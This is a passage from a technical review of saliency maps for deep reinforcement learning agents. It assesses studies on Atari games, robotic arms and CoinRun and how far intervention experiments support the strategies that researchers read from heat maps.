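| Reward collected | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Estimated state value | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the independent game, the display helps predict the reward but doesn't affect the action or the reward the agent earns by choosing it. A map of the state value that marks the display therefore correctly explains the prediction but not the agent's performance.

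*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives a similar example in a small grid world where going north is always best. In one square, the vertical coordinate scores −0.5 when the method explains the Q-value, because that square is farther from the goal than average. The coordinate scores zero for performance, because the agent would go north even if the coordinate were hidden. The reverse happens in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The agent has to block a winning line, so the opponent's two marks affect the outcome, but every feature scores zero for the predicted value because the agent predicts a draw in every position.

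A feature can also determine an action without affecting the outcome. If a road sign makes a car turn left at a junction where both routes are equally short, the sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to performance. So a map that correctly explains an action doesn't show that the marked object helps the agent succeed.

In the right half of the table, the display gets half the credit because it always appears with the ball, even though the toy agent ignores the display when it chooses "left". Filling in missing features independently of the known ones gives the ball 0.5 and the display 0, but creates frames that never occur. Beechey and colleagues mainly average over situations that do occur, because an agent's response to an impossible one is hard to interpret. They also say that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms. This is a serious limitation for a saliency map meant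 to show what the network uses, since objects in a game often appear together.

Averaging such scores over a game doesn't help either. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average contribution to the probability of an action is zero over the situations the agent visits. In the toy example, the ball contributes +0.5 to "left" when it is present and −0.5 when it is absent. Averaging signed behaviour maps over a long video would therefore produce an almost blank picture, even for the object that determines every move.

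The 2023 paper has a separate measure for a whole game, calculated by hiding a feature in every situation rather than in one and recording the reward. This could show how much a Seaquest agent depends on the oxygen gauge over many moves. It requires running the altered policy in the game, so a stored frame and a trained network are not enough.

Exact scores take even more computation here than for a single frame, because each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n features requires an average over all possible situations. Beechey and colleagues describe a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 situations as close to the practical limit. A DQN receives 28,224 numbers, so 2ⁿ would have almost 8,500 digits. In their 2023 paper, they suggest scoring groups of features in areas such as vision, which would bring the method close to an object map.

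Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train additional networks to estimate the scores. One network receives situations with some features replaced by a special value and learns to predict the original agent's action probabilities. Many situations look the same once features are hidden, so its best prediction is the average of the agent's probabilities across them, which the Shapley formula requires. Another network learns to predict the Shapley values.

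The additional network learns that the special value means missing information, whereas an agent's training does not teach it to treat a black patch that way. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the scores are exact if the networks are expressive enough and training finds the optimal solution. Neither condition is certain in practice, so an error in the map may come from the explanation networks rather than the agent.

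## What researchers have read from maps of trained agents

Researchers have mostly used saliency maps to describe what a trained agent seems to be doing. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers typically infer a strategy from maps of a few frames from one agent, and they rarely test the inference by experiment. For example, they may observe that a map of a Pong frame marks the ball, but "the agent is tracking the ball" is an inference, because it describes what the agent does with the information and predicts how it would act in other frames.

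### Gradient maps of scores, divers and medical kits

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, trained DQNs on Atari games and mapped the gradient of the value prediction. In Breakout, the player clears a wall of bricks worth 448 points and then faces a second wall worth the same. The best agents of the time scored about 450 of the possible 896 points. Only the score display distinguishes the second wall's screen from the first's, so they suspected that the network had overfitted to the digits and couldn't apply what it had learned to the second wall. Their maps of several games highlight the score display, and they concluded that the network bases its value estimates on it.

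The maps support the narrower claim that the estimate of future reward is sensitive to the digits. The score indicates how many bricks are left, so this sensitivity is not necessarily a fault. It also doesn't explain the poor results on the second wall. The agent often got stuck when only a few bricks remained, with the ball bouncing along a fixed path that missed them, and this alone could keep the score near 450. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels but did not do so.

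Beylier and colleagues later changed the colour of Breakout's score display and the wall above it, and found no measurable effect on the rewards of agents trained with four different algorithms. This is limited evidence about behaviour, because recoloured digits keep their shapes and agents that averaged 400 points or fewer would mostly have been playing the first wall of bricks.

The maps that Zahavy and colleagues made for Seaquest are more informative because other evidence supports the same reading. In one of three frames where a diver is available, the map marks the diver and the agent shoots at it. In another, the map marks both the diver and an enemy, and in the third it does not mark the diver. Zahavy and colleagues infer that the agent never learned what divers are for and sometimes treats them as enemies. A highlight alone can't establish this, because the agent could be about to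 rescue the diver or attack it. But the agent's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers, although the game rewards a rescue only after the player has collected six.

Wang and colleagues infer from two moments in Enduro that the advantage stream responds only when a car is immediately ahead. A researcher could check this for a whole game by measuring the advantage gradient and the distance to the next car in every frame.

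The same highlight can fit more than one explanation. In the medical-kit scenario in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, a map marks the lower left corner of the frame, where there are medical kits and no wall. The paper describes this region as reasonable, but an agent that seeks kits and one that avoids walls could both produce the same map.

### Strategies inferred from blur maps

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents that clearly exceeded human baselines in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They watched saliency videos of stretches of play and noted the strategies that stood out.

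The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, it marked only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that wins against this opponent, whose movements are deterministic, and so had little need to watch the ball. From the ordinary video alone, they had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

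The same maps could come from an agent that follows the ball closely. The blur leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact, so it may have worked out the ball's position from them. Playing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would help distinguish the explanations, because a memorized routine should fail while an agent that tracks the ball might still return it.

Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from ordinary video of Space Invaders whether the agent fired into dense groups of aliens or picked individual targets. The policy map marked one alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map then marked the same alien. They infer that the agent aims. The order of events supports this inference, but they describe selected sequences. Even without changing the game, they could have counted how often the marked alien was the next one the agent hit.

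The researchers expected the Breakout maps to mark possible tunnel sites from early in the game. Tunnelling means digging through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. Instead, the value map showed little activity in one frame, then marked the far left of the wall 20 frames later and for another 70 frames after that. They infer that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. For a different agent, Rosynski and colleagues circled a highlighted part of the wall in two gradient maps and similarly concluded that the agent was beginning to understand where to shoot.

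Zahavy and colleagues found related behaviour without saliency maps. They grouped 120,000 game situations by the activity of a DQN's last hidden layer. Once the agent entered the groups in which it was digging the left tunnel, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. This is better evidence of a distinct phase of play because it comes from the sequence of situations rather than from a few pictures.

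The tunnel highlight that Greydanus and colleagues describe is on the value map, so it concerns the reward the agent expects and does not establish whether the agent aims at the tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues found that their agent's value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion, but an agent that merely kept the ball in play could also expect more reward at that point. When Atrey and colleagues moved a tunnel sideways, the highlight did not follow it.

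### Explanations of why weak agents fail

Greydanus and colleagues also made policy maps of agents that never reached human baselines, hoping to find out what was wrong with them.

| Game | What the map marks | What it leaves out | What the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Corridors | Ghosts and Pac-Man | The agent locates itself by the corridors, whose appearance changes as it eats dots, and can't avoid ghosts |
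| Frostbite | The goal at the top | The platform it should jump to next | A distracting object keeps the agent from playing well |
| Enduro | Distant mountains | A nearby rival car | The agent probably steers by the mountains |

The Ms. Pac-Man map led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. This fact doesn't depend on how anyone reads the map. It is only a partial explanation, though, because an agent that is caught also loses the chance to eat more dots, so an agent that estimates future reward still has a reason to avoid ghosts.

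The two Enduro studies illustrate how an agent's score can influence the interpretation of its map. In the successful agent studied by Wang and colleagues, a highlight on the horizon is read as looking out for new cars, while in the weak agent, a highlight on the mountains, which stand on the horizon, is read as a distraction. The maps differ in method and in the output they explain, so both readings may be right. But a researcher who didn't know the scores might have struggled to tell the good sign from the bad one.

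### Object maps of two Ms. Pac-Man agents

Sundar used object maps to compare two agents with very different designs, Rainbow and a Value Prediction Network (VPN). Rainbow combines several improvements to the DQN. The VPN predicts abstract summaries of future situations and uses them to plan several steps ahead. Rainbow's average score in Ms. Pac-Man was almost twice the VPN's.

Sundar shows maps of three frames for each agent. In Rainbow's maps, pellets near Pac-Man and along its upcoming path strongly support the chosen action, while distant objects all have the same influence. In the VPN agent's maps, pellets in the direction of movement support the action and pellets in other directions count against it, but distant objects also have an effect. Sundar infers that the agents learned different value functions and suggests that this may help explain the gap in their scores. He found no useful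 explanation in the gradient maps of the same frames.

The maps show a difference in those six frames, but they can't explain the scores because the agents also differ in architecture and training. Sensitivity to distant pellets isn't clearly a weakness either, since Pac-Man has to eat them eventually.

Sundar also describes three frames from Frostbite, a game in which the agent jumps between rows of ice. In one, the object with the strongest support is in the lowest row, and the agent jumps down towards it. In another, it is in the row above, and the agent jumps up. These matches may not show that the map has found the agent's target, because the score measures an object's effect on the Q-value of the chosen action. A tile below the agent would probably raise Q(down) even if the agent jumped up. Maps of the other actions would show whether each action's map simply favours objects in that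 action's direction.

Iyer and colleagues judged by eye that an object map of a Ms. Pac-Man frame was more transparent than a gradient map, which marked only a vague region. However, the object map would look clear for any agent, because the object detector supplies the outlines before the researcher measures the network.

How a map looks can affect which agent a researcher studies. George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, built several Atari agents with attention units and also analysed them with the blur method. One design played well, but its attention maps didn't explain its actions well enough, so George moved on to a vision transformer with better maps. Choosing a network for its maps is reasonable if the aim is an interpretable agent, but it makes the plausibility of the final maps weak evidence about agents in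 general.

### Turning maps into measurements

Beylier and colleagues call their object-level sums of relevance a hierarchical attention profile, or h-profile, and use it to compare agents and to follow them over training. "Attention" here means an object's share of the saliency, and the agents have no attention units. Computing a profile takes four steps:

1. Collect 50 inputs that show every object of interest without overlaps, and label the pixels of each object.
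2. For each input, use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pass relevance from the output back to the last hidden layer. Keep the smallest set S of units that holds at least 90% of it.
3. Pass relevance from each of these units back to the pixels, and add it up over each object.
4. Multiply each sum by the relevance of its unit, add up the results and average over the inputs.

For an object o and a set of inputs X, this gives

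h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σ_{k∈S} Rₖ(x) · Σ_{p∈o} Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where Rₖ is the relevance of hidden unit k and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance that pixel p receives from that unit.

Suppose one unit has relevance 0.6 and passes 0.5 to the ball and 0.1 to the bricks. Another has relevance 0.3 and passes 0.1 to the ball and 0.6 to the bricks. The ball's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, and the bricks' score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24. If these are the only objects, the ball's share is 58% and the bricks' share is 42%.

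The researchers use the same 50 inputs throughout training, so a change in an agent's profile must come from its weights, not from different screens. This addresses the worry that saliency maps only mark edges in the image. But using the same inputs doesn't make the shares of two objects directly comparable. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, its share was already much larger before the network had learned anything about the game.

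### Results in Breakout and Pong

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. A2C and PPO train actor-critic agents. DQN learns to estimate the future reward for each action, and QR-DQN learns to estimate the whole distribution of that reward. In Breakout, the share of saliency on the bricks and score display fell early in training, and the share on the ball and paddle rose, before scores improved noticeably. Later in training, these shares came to differ between algorithms.

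To find out whether the profiles had anything to do with behaviour, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

| Algorithm | Final share of the bricks | Typical score | Δr with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | About 20% | About 400 | About 0 |
| QR-DQN | About 60% | About 400 | Close to −1 |
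| DQN | About 60% | About 200 | Close to −1 |

A value close to −1 means that the agent lost nearly all its reward. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO under normal conditions, so its weakness was not visible from that score alone.

The recolouring test matters because the bricks could get a large share of the saliency by affecting only the estimates of future reward, not the choice of action. The agents earned less reward when the bricks were recoloured, so their play depended on how the bricks looked. The test does not show what the agents used the bricks for, and it covers only one game and one kind of change.

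A further experiment points to the replay buffer as a cause. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in this buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from roughly 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the researchers averaged over only three agents per setting.

Profiles also differed between algorithms in the other games. The researchers measured this with a statistic that is 0 if agents trained with different algorithms are as alike as those trained with the same one, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. But each algorithm had its own settings, so the differences may not come from the learning rules.

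The second case study used three versions of Pong that the researchers programmed. One had a single ball, another added a second ball that earned no points, and in the third the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. In all three, the displayed scores had a large share of the saliency early in training, followed by the balls, the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle. The agent played better as its own paddle's share rose.

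Agents rewarded for both balls ended with the larger share on the second ball. Agents given no reward for the second ball had the larger share on the first, but still had some on the second. The researchers then gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share, but those given no reward for the second ball still hit it sometimes. Swapping the balls' colours and training again did not change the overall pattern.

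This is stronger evidence than a single map, because the profiles match choices the researchers measured separately. It is still a correlation, since the reward scheme could have shaped both the profiles and the choices.

### How far the saliency methods agree

LRP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method all gave the bricks a high share of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN. They also showed the same differences between algorithms in Breakout and Space Invaders, and the same preferences for each ball in Pong. The maps changed in broadly similar ways during training.

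The sizes of the shares were less stable across methods. For A2C and PPO, whose low brick share is part of the main finding, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share than the other methods did. In the custom Pong games, the three alternative methods assigned more saliency to the agent's score display than LRP did. The researchers suggest that blurry highlights around a paddle near the top of the screen may have spread onto the display.

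The methods also distribute saliency differently between objects and background. In the custom Pong games, LRP put most of it on the labelled objects, while each of the other methods put more than 60% on the background. A profile that compares only objects leaves out the background's share. Beylier and colleagues take LRP's concentration on objects as support for choosing it, but this makes the maps tidier without showing that they are more faithful. If the agents did respond to the background, the other methods' maps would be more faithful.

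Agreement between the four methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between four independent measurements, because LRP, plain gradients and SmoothGrad all work backwards through the same weights. The three alternative versions explain the activity of the last hidden layer instead of an action or a value, so they can mark features that have little effect on what the agent does.

### A simulated arm, robots and driving

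In the third case study, agents trained with PPO controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, using camera images and proprioception (information about the arm's joints and forces). In one task, the arm operated a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Proprioception's share rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and vision's share rose later, when the reward depended on parking the car.

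In the other task, a display showed a colour and the arm had to press the button that matched it, out of four. Proprioception had a larger share than vision. The buttons never moved, so Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where to reach and did not need to look at the buttons. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random, and the buttons' share rose significantly (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group).

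The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. The new agents scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the comparison is between agents that had mastered the task and agents that hadn't. With plain gradients, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they still reached for the old positions.

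*VLA-Trace*, *See like a Robot* and *Who Make Drivers Stop?* directly measured how much a robot or driving model depends on objects by hiding them from it. Their results are stronger evidence of reliance than a heat map, but they don't show how the model uses the object. If a robot fails when its target is hidden, it may have needed the target to plan its path or only to close its gripper at the right moment. Neither these three studies nor the Atari studies tested agents that operate a computer screen.

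### From a marked feature to a cause

A stable, repeatable profile can still mislead. In the custom Pong games, Beylier and colleagues programmed the opponent's paddle to stay at the same height as the first ball. If the paddle's share of the profile rises during training, the network has become more sensitive to the paddle, which makes it a feature worth testing. But the agent might be responding to the opponent's position or using the paddle as a large, easily visible marker of the ball's height. More maps of ordinary play wouldn't separate these explanations, because the paddle and the ball always move together. The researcher would have to change the game so that the paddle no longer follows the ball.

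## Testing readings of maps by changing the game or the network

Any reading of a saliency map implies predictions about situations the map doesn't show, and researchers can test the reading by creating those situations. For example, if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels in Breakout, it should also aim at a tunnel that someone has moved. Atrey and colleagues ran tests like this with gradient, perturbation and object maps of the same altered game states. They first counted how often earlier researchers had tested their readings.

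### An audit of 46 claims

The audit covered 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps of agents. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 of these papers.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
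| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat a highlighted area as something the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. Two are from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018). The third is from Rupprecht and colleagues, who inferred that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, then ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

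The three readings that came with a further test were based mainly on artificial pictures that the researchers generated to show what the network responds to, so perhaps no reading of an ordinary heat map was tested further. The percentage is only a rough guide to common practice, because 17 of the 46 claims are from a single paper by Yang and colleagues. The audit is also several years old, though Beylier and colleagues still cited its 7% in 2025 as a reason to check saliency against behaviour.

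Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are too vague to be shown false. Their example is Zahavy and colleagues' claim that a Seaquest agent misunderstood a diver as an enemy. "Misunderstanding" is hard to define for a network, but the criticism is a little harsh. If the agent's value estimates had risen whenever a diver was available, that would have counted against the claim.

### Changing pixels and changing the game

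Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why a saliency map can't test its own interpretation. In simplified form, it is a chain:

game state → pixels → network outputs → action → behaviour over time

The game state includes the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. A perturbation map is computed by changing the pixels directly, whereas a state intervention changes the game state that the pixels are rendered from.

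A person who interprets a map works backwards along this chain, from a highlight and some behaviour to a guess about which concept could have produced both. To test such guesses, Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by whether each one leaves the concept intact.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding faint noise to the image |
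| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that changes more than the researcher intended. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring the wall, for example, preserves the concept of a tunnel but not that of a tunnel on the left.

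Ordinary Atari games don't let a researcher set the state freely, so the team used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented games in which every part of the state is adjustable. They also propose a template for stating claims:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

If R corresponds to the concept X, the saliency of X should stay much the same when the state changes but X doesn't. An object's saliency here is the average saliency over a box around it.

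This prediction is reasonable, but it could fail even for an agent that recognizes every tunnel, because a tunnel may matter more to the next action when the ball is close to it. The template also includes behaviour, but it mainly compares saliency maps, so researchers can reject a claim about aiming without measuring where the agent sends the ball.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents with the standard convolutional network to play Breakout and Amidar. In Breakout, they tested the familiar hypothesis that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it.

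The researchers slid the whole wall of bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left. The highlight still didn't follow the tunnel, and mirroring the scene didn't reproduce the highlight on the other side.

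They conclude that the highlight depends heavily on location, which counts against the idea that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still aim at the original tunnel, since an agent that always digs in the same place could learn to send the ball through a gap only at those coordinates.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to tell how far it has got and which move comes next. The hypothesis was that the agent does this and therefore follows similar paths in each game.

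The researchers manipulated only the displayed score, in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They recorded the first 1,000 time steps and averaged over 50 samples. All four manipulations affected total reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display stayed close to its level in the normal game. They then correlated the difference in reward from the normal game with the difference in the display's saliency.

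| Manipulation | Object maps: correlation | p-value | Perturbation maps: correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reset | 0.274 | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Random score | 0.142 | 6.95 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fixed score | 0.041 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Falling score | 0.119 | 0.00015 | −0.09 | 0.0067 |

For gradient maps, the correlations were 0.281 for the random score, 0.286 for the fixed score and 0.261 for the falling score, all with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵.

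The paper's text and table are inconsistent on these results. According to the text, the object-map correlations are insignificant for all but one manipulation. In the table, only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant, and the other three p-values are very small.

The p-values are weak evidence in either case, because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent observations, and neighbouring steps of a game are closely related. The size of the correlations is more informative, and even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation. When a game ended in an early death, the researchers kept the last reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps. A death therefore changes both quantities, which may explain part of the correlation.

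Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied different rewards. But the experiment also supports part of the original reading. The maps marked the display, and changing only the display made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on it. Steady saliency would also be expected if the agent looks up its next move from the score, because it would keep using the display after the number became wrong. The maps couldn't show which property of the score mattered or how much worse the agent would play with a wrong score.

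### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The remaining hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. It was based on saliency maps in which enemies near the player seemed more salient. The researchers first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer and farther away and repeated the analysis. A negative correlation in the table means that an enemy was more salient when it was closer.

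| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved | Gradient map, ordinary play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 | −0.055 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 | −0.145 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 | −0.113 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 | −0.087 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 | −0.076 |

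The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, because the paper gives it a p-value of 0.35. For gradient maps with moved enemies, the paper lists every correlation and p-value as 0. A p-value of 0 makes no sense for a correlation of 0, so the saliency probably never varied in those tests.

Atrey and colleagues say that distance and saliency are not correlated. This is roughly true for object maps, except for enemy 4, but in the perturbation maps of ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer. These correlations are weak but consistent, so the visual impression had some basis. They mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that they came from something other than distance in ordinary play, such as where on the board the encounters happened.

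The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether the agent avoids enemies. The researchers measured distance as horizontal plus vertical steps, but Amidar's characters move along passages, so an enemy can be close by that measure and still have to travel far to reach the agent. A competent agent might also respond more to an enemy's direction than to its distance.

### What a failed prediction shows

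A prediction based on a saliency map can fail because the map is wrong, because a person misread it, or because the agent lacks the concept that the person had in mind. Huber and colleagues object to this ambiguity and to the manual work of formulating each hypothesis and inspecting the maps.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the test. The result casts doubt on the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, whichever of the three explanations is correct, but it is much less useful for choosing between saliency methods. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations of an agent's behavior, and that advice holds in all three cases.

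The Amidar experiments partly show whether the maps or their readers were wrong. The drop in reward indicates that the maps correctly marked the score. In the enemy experiment, observers misread the object maps of ordinary play, which mostly didn't contain the pattern they thought they saw.

The Breakout result is still ambiguous, but the researchers could resolve it by filling the tunnel with bricks and measuring how much the network's output changes, both with the tunnel in its original place and after moving it. If only the original tunnel affected the output, the maps would be right in both frames and the agent would lack a general concept of a tunnel. If both tunnels had the same effect, the map of the moved tunnel would be wrong. This check doesn't require anyone to judge what the highlight means, but it must measure the same output that the map explains.

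The paper acknowledges other limits of the method. Repeated interventions work poorly on agents with an internal memory. An agent may also divide the game into different concepts from those a person would use. Researchers using the template can then reject one human description after another without finding the right one.

### An extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man

Some readings have survived a test. Annasamy and Sycara built a DQN variant that compares each frame with 20 stored patterns, or keys, for every action. Each key stands for a fixed amount of future reward between −25 and 25, and the Q-value is an average of these amounts, weighted by how closely the frame matches each key. Another part of the network learns to reconstruct frames from their internal representation. Given a key instead, it produces a picture of the kind of frame in which the agent would expect, for example, a future reward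 of 25 from going right.

In Ms. Pac-Man, these pictures contained yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorized Pac-Man's positions and chose its moves accordingly. To test this, they put an extra pellet right next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent stayed on its usual path and did not eat the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down. The agent still shot from the far left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them.

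Both results fit the prediction, but each is a single hand-made example. An agent might also skip a pellet because the detour isn't worth it. Checking whether it collects pellets in similar positions elsewhere would be a useful control.

Annasamy and Sycara also measured how well the reconstructed pictures accounted for the agent's choices. They picked actions by comparing each frame with the pictures, and at best these matched the agent's own actions 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choice among nine actions. They would have taken a match of 80 to 90% as a sign of memorization. They suggest that poor reconstructions may explain the low match rate, but the pictures still leave much of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

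### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) changed the network instead of the game. Their agent played CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't memorize a route.

They applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer to find out which of its activations raised or lowered the state value. They then grouped the results into a few features, each a direction v in the layer's 32 channels, and labelled them by looking at the image patches that activated them most. One feature appeared to detect buzzsaws and another enemies moving left. To blind the agent to a feature, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

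P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activity that lies along v and keeps the rest. With only two channels, activities of (3, 5) and v = (1, 0), the next layer would receive (0, 5).

If the labels were right, each edited agent should fail at one kind of obstacle and play normally otherwise. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

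| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit raised failures at buzzsaws about 34-fold and had no measurable effect on other failures. The enemy edit was nearly as specific, though it also raised failures at right-moving enemies. Enemies can change direction, so an agent may overlook an enemy that is moving left and hit it after it turns.

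This is stronger evidence than a matching highlight, because the researchers predicted a particular pattern of failure and then counted it over thousands of levels. The last row of the table shows that when buzzsaws were invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 40% of the possible increase. Repeating the procedure made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways that the labelled feature doesn't cover.

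The edits test the features more directly than they test individual heat maps. Hilton and colleagues sometimes found scores with an unexpected sign, such as a buzzsaw feature that counted both for and against success in neighbouring positions. The maps still helped them find errors. When the state value jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step, they used the maps to trace the jump to a curved shape in the background that the network had misclassified as a coin.

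Random levels may partly explain why these readings held up. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two raters found between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers suggest that interpretable features tend to arise only if training is varied enough, but they call this hypothesis highly unproven, and the raters could partly guess which agent they were judging. If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain the failures in Breakout and Amidar, because an agent that always plays the same deterministic game has little need to learn a general concept of a tunnel or a nearby enemy.

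### Modified Atari games since 2024

In ordinary Pong, as in the custom versions by Beylier and colleagues, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a new kind of agent that calculates relations between objects, such as distances, and chooses actions with a decision tree that people can read. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. They changed the game to separate the paddle's movement from the ball's.

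To test whether ordinary convolutional agents used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, although maps of the same kinds of agent had marked the ball and both paddles. The game was still playable without seeing the opponent. When the researchers removed the opponent from their own agents' training input, those agents learned to play whether or not it was visible.

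Delfosse and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that such maps are faithful, but the maps marked the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. The mistake was to conclude from three sensible highlights that the agents played for sensible reasons. Testing whether the highlight on the ball was also correct would require hiding the ball while keeping the opponent visible.

Hiding the opponent also produces screens the agents never saw in training, which might harm their play by itself. Another version, LazyEnemy, reduces this problem. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent to its previous height. Everything stays visible, but the opponent no longer indicates where the ball is going.

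These versions belong to a larger collection, which *HackAtari* (2024) introduced with 50 variations of 16 games. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games by the time *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used it. Unlike ToyBox, which reimplements games, HackAtari overwrites values in the original games' memory, so researchers can test agents that others have already trained.

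Blüml and colleagues mostly tested changes that should make a game easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway. They tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, and every kind did clearly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, the most robust of the purely pixel-based agents, still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. About 130 people each practised one game and then played its variation. They did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games and worse in the other two, including Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

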